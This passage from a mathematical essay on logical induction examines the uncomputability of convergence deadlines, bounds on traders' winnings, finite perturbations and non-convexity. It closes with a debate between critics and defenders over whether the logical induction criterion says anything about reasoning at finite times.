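2. The second search goes through all whole numbers b and n with n > f(φ, 1/b). If it finds a price P_n(φ) of 1 − 1/b or less, the program answers "not provable".

For example, suppose f(φ, 1/10) is 5,000, meaning that if φ is a theorem, its price must be within 10 cents of a dollar from day 5,000 on. If φ costs 85 cents on day 6,200, it cannot be a theorem.

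If Γ proves φ, the first search ends, and the second never finds a missed deadline. If Γ does not prove φ, the first search runs forever, but the second ends because non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of φ below $1. For example, if the limit is 99.95 cents, the second search may find no missed deadline with b = 10 or b = 1,000. But it would find one with b = 10,000, because a theorem's price would have to be above 99.99 cents after its deadline, and the price of φ eventually stays below that. Without non-dogmatism, the price of an undecidable sentence could rise to $1 fast enough to meet every deadline, and neither search would end.

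The two searches together would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do if Γ is consistent. Suppose a program S could do this. Let R be a program that runs S on the sentence "R outputs 0", then outputs 1 if S answers "provable" and 0 if S answers "not provable". If S answers "provable", it is wrong, because Γ can prove that R outputs 1 and so cannot also prove that R outputs 0. If S answers "not provable", it is also wrong, because R then outputs 0 and Γ can prove that it does.

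The proof uses few properties specific to logical inductors, so it also applies to the method of pricing each sentence at $0 until a proof of it appears and at $1 from then on. Under this method, each price changes at most once, but no program can compute how long to wait for the change.

### One margin is enough

The second search needs deadlines for every margin, because the limiting price of an undecidable sentence can be very close to $1. A slightly different argument shows that deadlines for the single margin ε = 0.01 are also uncomputable.

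Suppose a program could compute these deadlines. Given φ, we could look for a day after the deadlines of both φ and "not φ" on which the two prices add up to less than $1.50. Such a day exists because the sum tends to $1. If Γ proves φ, then φ costs more than 99 cents that day. If Γ refutes φ, then "not φ" costs more than 99 cents, so φ costs less than 51 cents. We could therefore use the price of φ to distinguish theorems from refutable sentences, although this method might give either answer for undecidable ones. But Γ always decides "R outputs 0", so the program R rules out this method as well.

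### Pointwise and uniform convergence

Suppose the sentence φ_k costs $0 before day 10^k and $1 from then on. These prices converge *pointwise*, which means that each sentence has a day after which its price stays close to its limit. They do not converge *uniformly*, which would require a single such day for all sentences. On day 1,000, for example, φ_1, φ_2 and φ_3 cost $1, but all the others still cost $0. The day on which φ_k reaches its limiting price is still easy to compute, since it is 10^k.

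No logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic converges uniformly, even on theorems alone. If every theorem cost more than 99 cents after some day N, a program could give N as the deadline for every sentence. Such a program would exist even if nobody knew N.

No computable function of a sentence's length can supply the deadlines either. Let F(L) be the last day on which some theorem of at most L characters costs 99 cents or less. F(L) is finite because there are finitely many such theorems. If a computable function were at least F(L) for every L, it would supply deadlines for all sentences, which is impossible. So F(L) exceeds any given computable function, such as 10^L or a tower of L tens, for infinitely many L.

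### Deadlines that become available with a proof

The function f must give an answer for every sentence. A program that only has to answer for theorems can compute deadlines, but it must wait for each theorem's proof.

Consider a trader that, on day m, runs the deductive process for m steps. For each sentence output by then, it buys

2^m / max(1, 2^m·(1 − p))

shares, where p is the sentence's price. These sentences are true in every plausible world, so the trader cannot lose. On each sentence, it gains 2^m·(1 − p) dollars or $1, whichever is smaller. If one of them cost 1 − 2^(−m) or less on infinitely many days, the trader would gain $1 on each of those days and exploit the market. So there is a day N from which all the sentences it buys cost more than 1 − 2^(−m).

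Let c(φ) be the number of steps the deductive process takes to output φ. The price of a theorem φ then stays above 1 − ε from step max(N, c(φ), log₂(1/ε)) onwards. To compute c(φ), a program has to run the deductive process until it outputs φ, and if φ is not provable, the program runs forever. This bound therefore doesn't help determine whether φ is provable.

For some classes of sentences, such as those about particular digits of π, we know that the deductive process will eventually prove or refute every sentence. Some program therefore computes deadlines for the whole class, but we do not know which program, because the argument gives no value for N.

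Prices can rise earlier for a sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write out. Provability induction and the related result about later prices imply that, for any fixed ε > 0, the price of the nth theorem, φ_n, stays above 1 − ε from day n onwards for all but finitely many n. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the halting problem, showing that if an efficient program lists Turing machines that all halt, the price on day n of "the nth machine halts" tends to 1 as n grows, however long the machines run. This does not solve the halting problem, because the price on day n does not tell us whether every machine on the list halts, or whether n is one of the finitely many exceptions.

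*Logical Induction* also considers machines that run forever although the theory cannot prove it. The limiting price of "this machine halts" is above 0 for each of them, by non-dogmatism. But for any computable function g, the price on day n of "the nth machine halts within g(n) steps" tends to 0.

### Counting errors without dating them

We can sometimes bound the number of errors without being able to compute when the last one occurs. Neri and Powell (2024), in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, credit Ernst Specker with first observing that a convergent sequence may have no computable rate of convergence. For example, if we number all programs, we can let x_n be the sum of 2^(−k) over every program k that halts within n steps. This sequence never falls and never exceeds 1, so it can rise by 0.1 at most ten times. But if we could compute, for every k, a step by which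 the sequence is less than 2^(−k) from its limit, we could solve the halting problem, because if program k has not halted by that step, it never will.

We can still say how soon the sequence must have a quiet stretch. If we divide the first 11,000 steps into eleven stretches of 1,000, the sequence cannot rise by 0.1 in all of them, so it must change by less than 0.1 in at least one. Neri and Powell use the term "rate of metastability" for a bound on how far we must look to find such a stretch. According to *Generalized fluctuation bounds for stochastic algorithms in the presence of compactness* (2026), explicit bounds of this kind are typically available even when computable rates of convergence are not. In LIA, the limit on traders' total winnings restricts how often the price of a sentence can swing by a given amount, so quiet stretches must occur there too. The price may still swing again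 after any of them.

Solomonoff's universal semimeasure has a similar guarantee. If the shortest description of a sequence of bits is 1,000 bits long, the semimeasure gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) explains that we can say nothing useful about the semimeasure's accuracy at a particular time, because it has to work for every computable source. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, by contrast, the typical error after n observations is proportional to 1/√n. The limit on the number of the semimeasure's errors also depends on the length of the shortest description, which no program can compute.

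The bound on errors can fall sharply as observations come in. Chernov and his co-authors consider a sequence that repeats one random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels forever. The image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original bound allows millions of errors. Their bound depends on how much of the description is still unknown, and after the first image it allows only a small constant number of errors.

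A corresponding bound holds for a Bayesian who starts with a list of candidate distributions and gives the true one weight w. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* explains that the expected number of predictions that miss the true probability by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². With w = 1/1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 691. It does not give a rate of convergence, because a bad prediction can follow a million good ones.

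### Computing time and the number of days

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices need to converge, but they leave its exact form open. For example, trader k joins LIA on day k, but the proof would also work if it joined on day 2^k. On day 1,000, nine traders would then be active instead of 1,000, which reduces the computation. But trader 20 would not join until day 1,048,576, and any mispricing that only it exploits could last until then.

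*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses a similar schedule for an algorithm that chooses actions by comparing hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended action and a promised reward. Only finitely many hypotheses are active at any time. The computation needed to simulate them is at most the number of active hypotheses times an upper bound on the computation needed for one.

Even with this saving, the prices cannot be computed in polynomial time. If they could, an efficient trader could compute in advance the price of χ_n, the sentence which states that its own price on day n is below 50 cents, and so know whether χ_n is true. The trader could then place a fixed order for that day, which would satisfy the continuity requirement, and exploit the market by betting on one such sentence after another. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic therefore needs more computing time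 than any of the traders it has to withstand.

*Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* gives a related result for machines that predict a sequence of bits. A machine that runs in time O(f(n)) cannot, in general, match every other predictor with the same time limit, even up to a constant factor. For example, suppose each bit is the one to which the machine assigns the lower probability. Another predictor can then run the machine and predict the less likely bit, with little extra computation.

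### Traders with exponential time

A logical inductor built to withstand polynomial-time traders also contains one that withstands exponential-time traders, which run in at most c·2^(n^c) steps for some constant c. Garrabrant proves this in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*. If the prices P_n form a logical inductor over the deductive process D_n, then the prices on days 2^(2^n) (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296 and so on) form a logical inductor over D_(2^(2^n)) against exponential-time traders.

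Suppose an exponential-time trader exploited this sparse sequence. A second trader could then exploit the original sequence by placing the first trader's nth order on day 2^(2^n) and doing nothing on all other days. The second trader is efficient because its time limit on each day is polynomial in the day number, and 2^(2^n) eventually exceeds c·2^(n^c) for every c. For example, if the first trader needs 2^(n²) steps to compute its nth order, its fifth order takes about 34 million steps, and the second trader places that order on day 4,294,967,296. The original prices would therefore violate the logical induction criterion.

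The double exponent is necessary for this argument because, if the days were 2^(2n), a polynomial time limit would allow only 2^(kn) steps for some constant k, and 2^(n²) eventually exceeds that.

Every price in the sparse sequence also appears in the original. The sparse sequence numbers the days differently, which gives traders more time per day, so the choice of a complexity class is partly a choice of time scale. The deductive process also speeds up. If D_n contains the theorems with proofs of at most n characters, the new inductor has all those with proofs of up to 4.3 billion characters by its fifth day. The theorem therefore does not show that the original prices cannot be exploited by exponential-time traders at the original pace.

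The converse of the theorem is false. If we replaced the prices on all days outside the sparse sequence with zeros, the sparse sequence would still withstand exponential-time traders, but the full sequence would not even converge. Any inductor that withstands exponential-time traders also withstands polynomial-time traders over the same deductive process, because every polynomial-time trader is also an exponential-time trader.

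Renumbering the days can make the deadlines look much earlier. If a theorem's price settles on day 4,294,967,296 of the original sequence, it settles by day 5 of the sparse one. But the sparse sequence is itself a logical inductor over the same theory, so a program that could compute its deadlines would solve the halting problem in the same way.

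## What the algorithm can believe at finite times

The logical induction criterion does not restrict prices on any finite set of days. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its price for "0=1" to $1 on each of the first million days. A trader that sells one share of "0=1" on each of those days takes no risk, since it receives $1 per share and can never owe more than that. Once the deductive process refutes "0=1", the trader is $1 million ahead. But exploiting the market requires unlimited gains, so this trader does not exploit it.

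### Changing finitely many days

If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property *closure under finite perturbations*.

The proof converts a trader that exploits one market into a trader that exploits the other. Using the same strategy in both markets may not work, because a trader can keep referring to old prices. For example, suppose a trader buys a number of shares of φ each day equal to φ's price in dollars on day 1. If φ cost 50 cents on day 1 in the first market and nothing in the second, the trader buys half a share a day in the first market and none in the second. The new trader therefore contains a table of the first market's prices for the days when the markets differ, and uses those instead of the second market's prices. Once the markets agree, it makes the same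 trades as the original trader makes in the first market. The earlier trades change its net worth by at most a fixed amount, so it exploits the second market.

The new trader has to look up prices in this table within polynomial time. That is easy if the table is finite, as it is for LIA, which gives only finitely many sentences a nonzero price on any day. *Logical Induction* states the theorem for all markets, but it can fail for those with infinitely many nonzero prices a day. Let χ_n again be the sentence that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Suppose we change a logical inductor's prices on day 1 so that, for every n above 1, "n=n" costs $1 if χ_n is true and nothing if χ_n is false. A program can compute these prices, though slowly. A trader can look up the day-1 price p of "n=n" and buy 2p − 1 shares of χ_n on day n, that is, buy one share if χ_n is true and sell one if it is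 false. Since χ_n costs about 50 cents on day n, the trader gains about 50 cents each time. If it waits for each bet to settle before making the next, it exploits the changed market. The theorem therefore needs the changed price lists to be finite, or at least quick to compute.

With that condition, any finite run of price lists is the beginning of some logical inductor, so nobody can tell from a program's first billion days of output whether the program is a logical inductor. LIA could even start from a history of absurd prices and calculate later prices from there. TradingFirm might gain a lot on the absurd days, but that gain would be finite, and MarketMaker would limit its gain to 2^−n on each later day n, so the proof would still work.

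Under Cromwell's rule, named by Dennis Lindley, only logical truths and falsehoods should have probability 1 or 0. A Bayesian who breaks the rule can never recover, because conditioning leaves a probability of 0 at 0. Garrabrant and colleagues consider extending the rule to mathematics, so that no sentence would have a probability of 0 or 1 until someone had proved or refuted it. Logical inductors do not obey this extended rule. One might assign probability 1 for a while to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four. It can recover because it does not update its prices by conditioning, so a price can be 0 one day and 60 cents the next.

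The freedom to rewrite prices on early days also helps in proofs. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, or 1 if the quotient is larger than 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices given ψ form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ as an extra axiom. If "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents and ψ costs 50, a trader can buy one share of the first and sell 0.4 shares of the second at no net cost. If ψ is false, the trader gains and owes nothing. If ψ is true, the trader owes 40 cents and holds a share that pays $1 if φ is true, just as if it had bought φ for 40 cents. This fails when the price of ψ is 0, because the conditional price would require dividing by 0. But if ψ is consistent with the theory, its limiting price is above 0, so its price is close to 0 on only finitely many days, and the proof can overwrite the prices on those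 days. Conditional prices on the overwritten days may be meaningless.

### Averaging two logical inductors

Changing a logical inductor's beliefs on infinitely many days can stop it from being a logical inductor, even if the changes look harmless. For example, Sam Eisenstat asked whether averaging two logical inductors over the same deductive process always gives a logical inductor, and Garrabrant showed in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* that it doesn't always.

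Let P be any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, and let χ_n state that P's price for χ_n on day n is below 50 cents. This price tends to 50 cents as n grows. Let f(n) be the number of steps it takes to compute the price, and so to find out whether χ_n is true. Build a second logical inductor Q by the same method as LIA, but with all traders that run in time polynomial in f(n). These include all the efficient traders, so Q meets the criterion. They also include traders that have enough time on day n to compute whether χ_n is true. Q's price for χ_n on day n therefore tends to $1 over the true sentences and to $0 over the false ones.

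In the average of P and Q, χ_n costs about 75 cents on day n if it is true and about 25 cents if it is false. An efficient trader can use the price to tell which of these sentences are true, though it can't work this out on its own. It might buy 4p − 2 shares at a price p, up to a limit of one share bought or sold, so it buys about one share at 75 cents and sells about one at 25. It gains about 25 cents on each bet, and it exploits the average if it waits for each bet to settle before making the next.

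Unequal weights do not help. If Q has a weight of 90% and P has 10%, the prices are about 95 and 5 cents, and the trader gains about 5 cents a bet. The average still has coherent limiting prices, and its price for each χ_n converges to the right value. It fails only when we consider its price for χ_n on day n, over infinitely many n.

A commenter on the post asked whether averaging the limiting prices of logical inductors always gives the limiting prices of some logical inductor. Someone replied that each logical inductor needs a program, so there are only countably many of them and only countably many lists of limiting prices. Two different lists can be mixed in uncountably many proportions, so most of the mixtures can't be the limit of any logical inductor. The discussion left open whether all mixtures in rational or computable proportions are limits.

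### Sentences that no trader mentions

Given an order for the traders and the rational numbers, LIA has definite prices on each day, and many of the early ones are 0. Only the first n traders are active on day n, and MarketMaker gives a price of 0 to every sentence that none of them trades that day. If none of the first ten traders trades "1+1=2" or "1+1≠2" on day 10, both have a price of 0, even if the deductive process has already output "1+1=2".

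MarketMaker doesn't carry prices over from one day to the next either. Suppose only one trader trades φ, on odd days only, and the price reaches 80 cents on those days. On every even day, the price is zero. The price settles only when traders that profit from the swings join the market.

A single short program can trade the first n sentences of some standard list on day n, so trading on a sentence can begin before a trader written specifically for it joins. But until traders with better information join, the sentence's price reflects only that program's rule.

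### Eight days of prices

A small example shows how MarketMaker's tolerance affects the first days. Suppose trader 1 buys 0.8 − p shares of an undecided sentence φ at price p, and all other traders are idle. Trader 1's weights across all its budgets sum to 1/2, so the combined order is (0.8 − p)/2 shares. The budgets don't limit its trades here, because at the prices below, its net worth never drops below zero, whether φ is true or false. MarketMaker tries prices in the order 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and so on.

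If the combined order is to buy, the largest gain occurs when φ is true. If it is to sell, the largest gain occurs when φ is false. The table gives the results for each price in dollars:

| Price tried | Shares bought | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/2 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 1/3 | 0.2333 | 0.1556 |
| 2/3 | 0.0667 | 0.0222 |
| 1/4 | 0.275 | 0.2063 |
| 3/4 | 0.025 | 0.0063 |
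| 1/5 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 2/5 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 3/5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 4/5 | 0 | 0 |

On day n, MarketMaker takes the first price for which the largest gain is at most 2^−n:

| Day | Gain allowed | Price of φ | Largest gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 2/3 | 0.0222 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 2/3 | 0.0222 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 3/4 | 0.0063 |
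| 7 | 0.0078 | 3/4 | 0.0063 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 4/5 | 0 |

The price first changes on day 2, because the possible gain at a price of 0 is 40 cents and the limit is 25 cents. MarketMaker tries $1 next and accepts it, because the gain there is only 10 cents. On day 4, the limit is 6.25 cents, so $1 fails. The prices 1/2 and 1/3 also fail, with gains of 7.5 and about 15.6 cents, and MarketMaker accepts 2/3, where the gain is about 2.2 cents. On day 6, the limit falls below 2.2 cents, so MarketMaker rejects 2/3 and 1/4 and accepts 3/4, where the gain is about 0.6 cents. On day 8, that gain is also over the limit. MarketMaker rejects 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5 and accepts 4/5, where trader 1 does not trade. The price stays there as long as the other traders remain idle.

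The price of φ goes from 0 on day 1 to $1 on day 2, although nobody has learned anything about φ. A different search order would give different prices. If 1/2 came first, φ would cost 50 cents for three days and 2/3 of a dollar on day 4. If 4/5 came first, it would cost 80 cents from the start. In the original order, "not φ" costs nothing on all eight days because nobody trades it, so the two prices add up to 0 on day 1, $1 on days 2 and 3, and 80 cents on day 8.

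Later traders start equally slowly. Trader k joins on day k with a total weight of 2^−k, which equals the gain that MarketMaker allows that day. If trader 20 used this strategy and no one else traded, the price of φ would be $0 through day 20, $1 on days 21 and 22, and $0.80 from day 27 on.

### A theorem at 80 cents

Suppose the deductive process outputs φ on day 9. The price does not move, because trader 1 still trades nothing at 80 cents. Only another trader can correct the price.

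Let trader 20 buy one share of φ every day, whatever the price. Its total weight is 2^−20, or about a millionth, while that of trader 1 is 1/2. The combined order is

(0.8 − p)/2 + 2^−20,

which is zero at p = 0.8 + 2^−19. Trader 20 has raised the price by about two ten-thousandths of a cent. It gains 20 cents a day, and trader 1, which now sells 2^−19 shares a day at a price that is too low, loses about 0.00004 cents a day.

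The price can rise further only when trader 1's budgets run out. In its first eight days, trader 1 gained 91 cents (given that φ is true), so the version with a $1 budget can lose $1.91. Losing that much takes about 5 million days. The remaining versions then have a total weight of 1/4, so the price moves twice as far from 80 cents and they lose money twice as fast. The $2 version lasts another 1.3 million days, the $3 version about half as long, and so on. The price stays below 81 cents for about 7.6 million days, then reaches $1 in fewer than a thousand more days. By then, trader 20 has gained about $1.5 million.

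This calculation is for an imaginary list with two active traders. On a complete list, infinitely many other traders would also buy φ, and some of them might have a low number. But the calculation shows that the delay comes from the weights, which let an early trader with a bad rule outbid a later one with a good rule until the early trader runs out of money. MarketMaker's tolerance does not cause the delay, because it is negligible after a few dozen days.

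### The most that a trader can win

LIA does limit how much any trader can gain. Let N be the net worth of trader k with a budget of b dollars, on any day and in any world plausible on that day. By the dominance inequality, TradingFirm's net worth in that world is at least 2^(−k−b)·N − 2. MarketMaker keeps it below 1. So 2^(−k−b)·N is less than 3, and

N < 3·2^(k+b).

For k = 20 and b = 1, the limit is 3·2^21 = $6,291,456. This bound and all the figures in the rest of this section are calculated from the inequalities in *Logical Induction*. The bound is the most that the proof permits, not a prediction of what LIA would do.

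The bound holds for LIA but not for every logical inductor. If trader 1 sells a share of "0=1" every day, it can never gain as much as $12 from LIA with a $1 budget, but it gains $1 million from the altered market at the start of this section.

The bound also limits how often LIA can make a mistake. Suppose a trader has a budget of $1 and buys only true sentences, at 90 cents each. If it buys one share at a time, it gains 10 cents per bet. If it reinvests nearly all its wealth, each win multiplies its wealth by almost 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The table gives the approximate number of wins at which each strategy would reach the bound:

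| Trader's number | Bound on net worth | Wins, one share at a time | Wins, reinvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 120 | 24 |
| 10 | $6,144 | 61,000 | 83 |
| 20 | $6,291,456 | 63 million | 150 |
| 100 | $7.6 × 10^30 | 7.6 × 10^31 | 675 |

The trader has to hold back a little money. If it staked everything, its net worth would be −$1 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false, and Budgeter would stop it from trading again. If it stakes 99% of its wealth each time, trader 20 can win at most 150 such bets.

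The number of wins a trader needs to reach its bound also depends on how wrong the prices are. Trader 20 needs about 23 wins if true sentences cost 50 cents, and about 1,560 if they cost 99 cents.

A larger budget does not reduce the number of wins the trader needs. With $2 instead of $1, it starts with twice as much money, but its bound is also twice as high, so it needs the same number of wins. With $10, it starts with ten times as much money, but its bound is 512 times as high, so it would need about 37 more wins than with $1 to reach the bound.

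Placing a useful trader near the start of the list therefore makes a large difference, and the proof allows any order. It also allows weights that fall more slowly with the trader's number. For example, the weights could be 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 2^−k. Because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … also adds up to 1, all the traders together could still cost TradingFirm no more than $2. The bound would then be 3·k(k + 1)·2^b, or $2,520 for trader 20 with a $1 budget. In the example with two traders, φ would reach $1 after about 3,300 days instead of 7.6 million. The price would still be wrong for years, but the exponential growth with k comes only from the choice of weights.

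Even with the original weights, LIA may correct an error long before a particular trader reaches its bound. A trader with a lower number may exploit the same error. Several traders may also make the same bet, in which case the limit applies to their weighted total.

### Waiting for bets to settle

We can convert a number of bets into a number of days only if we know how long each bet takes to settle. A trader that has staked nearly all its wealth on a sentence cannot bet again until the deductive process decides that sentence. If every bet settles within 100 days, 150 bets take at most 15,000 days.

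Settlement delays are often much longer. Suppose D_n again contains the theorems with proofs of at most n characters. If the shortest proof of φ_n has 2n characters, a bet on φ_n on day n settles on day 2n. If each bet is placed when the previous one settles, the day number doubles with every bet. When the first bet is on day 1, the 150th settles on day 2^150, or about 10^45. Trader 20 can't start until day 20, so its 150th bet settles on a day twenty times later. Until then, the proof permits LIA to price each φ_n at 90 cents on day n.

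A trader that spreads its money over several sentences faces the same delay, because each dollar still comes back only after the day number has doubled. Between day 1 and day D, the trader can multiply its money by at most about (1/0.9)^(log₂ D), which is roughly D^0.15. By day 1 million, $1 can grow to at most about $8.

Larger errors can't last nearly as long. If the theorems cost 50 cents, trader 20 doubles its money with each win and would reach its bound after 23 bets, on about day 168 million. A trader that never reinvests and buys one share at a time at 90 cents would take far longer, reaching its bound around day 2^63,000,000, a number with about 19 million digits.

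Longer delays have an even greater effect. If a bet made on day n settles on day 2^n, a trader that starts on day 20 settles its first bet on day 1,048,576 and its second on day 2^1,048,576. Provability induction still holds, but the proof gives no useful limit on how long the error can last.

A trader that profits from changes in the price of a single sentence can sell its shares back to the market, so it does not have to wait for the deductive process to decide the sentence. If the price of φ keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader that spends nearly all its money at 40 cents and sells at 60 multiplies its wealth by about 1.5 each time. If that is trader 20, the price can make this rise only about 39 times, even if no proof ever decides φ.

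## Whether eliminating errors in sequence is good reasoning

LIA corrects its errors one at a time. Each trader on its list profits from a particular kind of error, and the error disappears once that trader has joined the market and won enough money to move prices. Garrabrant and colleagues regard the logical induction criterion as part of what good reasoning is, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, is similarly cautious.

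Critics soon objected that the criterion is too weak to be of much interest. Their argument has three premises:

1. The criterion depends only on whether the market eventually corrects an error, not on when.
2. On any given day, LIA has taken only finitely many traders into account, and infinitely many have yet to join.
3. The order in which the traders join is arbitrary.

They conclude that someone who knows only that a program is a logical inductor knows nothing about its prices on a given day. This is correct, because a program remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. The dispute is over how much this matters.

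### Newton's method and a list of fractions

In slides for a talk on the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate how a belief should change with thought. The probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 might be 10% after a minute, 1% after a day and 0% in the limit. The criterion guarantees only the 0% in the limit. A market can meet the criterion whether it takes a day or 10^100 days to correct an underpriced theorem.

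To show why this matters, the critics compare two ways to find a number at which a function is zero. One is Newton's method, which follows the function's slope from one guess to the next. For the function x² − 2, whose positive root is √2, it replaces a guess x with x − (x² − 2)/(2x). Starting from 1, the next four guesses are 3/2, 17/12, 577/408 and 665857/470832, the last of which is correct to eleven decimal places.

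The other way is to test every rational number in turn and keep the best one so far. This also converges to √2. But if we test the fractions between 1 and 2 in order of their denominators, we have to test about 67 billion before finding one as accurate as Newton's fourth guess. In a less convenient order, it could take any number of tests to get even the first decimal place right. The critics say that such a method meets the definition of convergence but defeats its purpose, and that LIA's list of traders is similar.

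Defenders of the criterion reply that convergence is obvious for the list of fractions but was not obvious for logical inductors. For example, the sentence χ, which states that its own price is below 50 cents, seems at first to give a trader a sure profit at any price. Proving a weak property can also be a step towards proving stronger ones. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who agree on which events have probability zero will eventually make nearly the same predictions from the same observations. Their theorem is considered a classic even though it doesn't give a rate of convergence either.

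The defenders also find the list of fractions contrived in a way that LIA is not, though they admit that this is subjective. LIA does contain such a list, because MarketMaker finds each day's prices by trying rational numbers in turn. However, this search finds prices within a known tolerance on the same day, so it takes computing time but doesn't leave errors in place for later days. The comparison fits the list of traders better, since LIA cannot move a useful trader up the list.

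### Whether any method could do better

A theorem such as provability induction applies to each sequence of sentences separately. On day 1,000, LIA uses 1,000 traders, and the price is still far from $1 for infinitely many sequences of theorems.

The defenders answer that every method has this limitation. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until day one million, no evidence before then can distinguish them. A Bayesian takes longer to accept a hypothesis with a lower prior probability, and people take longer to notice a complicated pattern than a simple one.

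They add that it would be unreasonable to require a day after which no trader can make a large profit. For example, a thousand sentences give the possible values of three consecutive digits of π at some extremely distant position. Exactly one of them is true, and until someone can compute the digits, a sensible price for each is 0.1 cents. A trader whose program happens to contain the right digits can buy the true sentence and multiply its money by 1,000. The market's prices were still reasonable, because there was no way to tell beforehand that the program contained the right digits. Similar sentences exist for every later day, so large profits like this remain possible.

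On this view, withstanding even finitely many traders is an achievement, because a single efficient trader can check a growing set of sentences for coherence, search for proofs in many ways and look for many statistical patterns at once.

The critics take the impossibility of a stronger guarantee as evidence against the framework. The paper itself introduced the idea of withstanding all efficient traders, and if that idea yields only weak theorems and rules out the obvious improvement, they argue, it may be the wrong way to think about the problem.

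This response is unconvincing for deadlines, because no program can compute how long to wait for a proof, even in a market that has no traders and prices every sentence at $0 until a proof appears. The response is stronger for the number of errors, because LIA limits how much each trader can win, but the criterion doesn't require any such limit.

One could add LIA's limit to the criterion, but the effect would depend on the order of the traders. For a budget of $1, the limit is below $1 million only for the first 17 traders. If the trader that gains $1 million by selling shares of "0=1" for a million days comes later in the list, the stronger criterion would still allow its gain.

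### The order of the traders

LIA is a logical inductor whatever order its traders come in, even if the first trillion are nonsense. A guarantee that holds for every order can't be stronger than the guarantee for the worst order. The critics compare LIA to a program that writes out all possible strings of characters, which isn't a good author even though it will eventually produce a great novel.

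The defenders reply that we can put simple traders first, because we expect simple patterns to be more useful. The order then reflects a prior judgement, as a Bayesian's initial probabilities do. Each trader could have a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits.

Sorting the traders by length without changing the weights would achieve much less, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a trader has a 40-bit program and a billion shorter programs come before it. LIA's original formula gives it a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000,000), but the proof would also allow a weight of 2^(−40). If the trader has a budget of $1 and reinvests its winnings in true sentences at 90 cents, it reaches its limit after about 280 wins with the larger weight, compared with 6.6 billion under the original formula.

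This still leaves the choice of a programming language. For Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, changing the language changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor. The defenders acknowledge they do not know whether the prices of logical inductors have a similar property.

The critics would welcome results about a well-chosen order, but they think that the order, rather than the criterion, would then explain the algorithm's success. They contrast LIA with *structural risk minimisation*, a statistical method developed by Vladimir Vapnik. Suppose we want to fit a curve to some data and don't know whether to use a straight line, a parabola or a polynomial of higher degree. A more flexible class of curves always fits the data at least as well, but a good fit is then weaker evidence of accuracy on new data. The method adds a penalty to each class's error on the data and chooses the class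 with the lowest total. The penalty grows with the flexibility of the class and shrinks as the number of observations grows. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, which for yes-or-no hypotheses is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

With enough data, the method would find a good class whatever order the classes were in. But the critics point out that the error bound depends on a class's flexibility, so the usual order helps the method get good results from limited data. The order of LIA's list has no comparable justification.

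According to the defenders, the order of the classes is also chosen in advance. For any list of hypotheses h_1, h_2, h_3, ..., we can let class n contain the first n of them. The method still works, but it needs a lot of data if the best hypothesis comes late in the list. Low-degree polynomials are a good place to start because most functions we meet in practice are fairly smooth.

A simple version of the error bound helps to settle this. Give each yes-or-no hypothesis a weight w so that the weights add up to at most 1. After n independent observations, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that, for every hypothesis, the error rate on the data is within

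√((ln(1/w) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

of the true error rate. With 10,000 observations and δ = 5%, the margin is about 3 percentage points for a hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−20) and about 6 points for one with a weight of 2^(−100). A much lower weight therefore does only moderate harm.

The same is true of LIA if we count settled bets. In the example with true sentences at 90 cents, trader 100 needs only about 4.5 times as many wins as trader 20 to reach its limit. In both methods, the evidence required grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/w). But a statistician knows how many observations there are and assumes that they are independent, whereas a trader may have to wait arbitrarily long for each bet to settle. The critics are right that structural risk minimisation offers a more useful guarantee, but this is more because of settlement delays than because of the order.

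### Stopping the list at trader N

Suppose we change LIA so that no more traders join after trader N, where N is a number far too large to write out. In general, the changed algorithm is no longer a logical inductor, because later traders may exploit it. But its prices match LIA's through day N, so nobody could ever observe a difference. The critics conclude that the traders after N, which the criterion needs, are irrelevant to how well the algorithm reasons in practice.

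The defenders reply that the changed algorithm keeps its guarantee for the first N traders. For example, a single suitable trader is enough to ensure that the prices of a given sequence of theorems eventually stay within ε of $1. If that trader is among the first N, the result still holds for that sequence and that ε.

The critics respond that the theorems in *Logical Induction* assume that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Without this assumption, one would have to work out again which results hold, and only finitely many of the infinitely many individual guarantees would remain.

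Both sides are right about the mathematics. Only LIA meets the criterion, but the changed algorithm is exactly as good if we care about prices on days within a human lifetime. Any advantage on those days must come from which traders are near the start of the list.

### When convergence has no computable deadline

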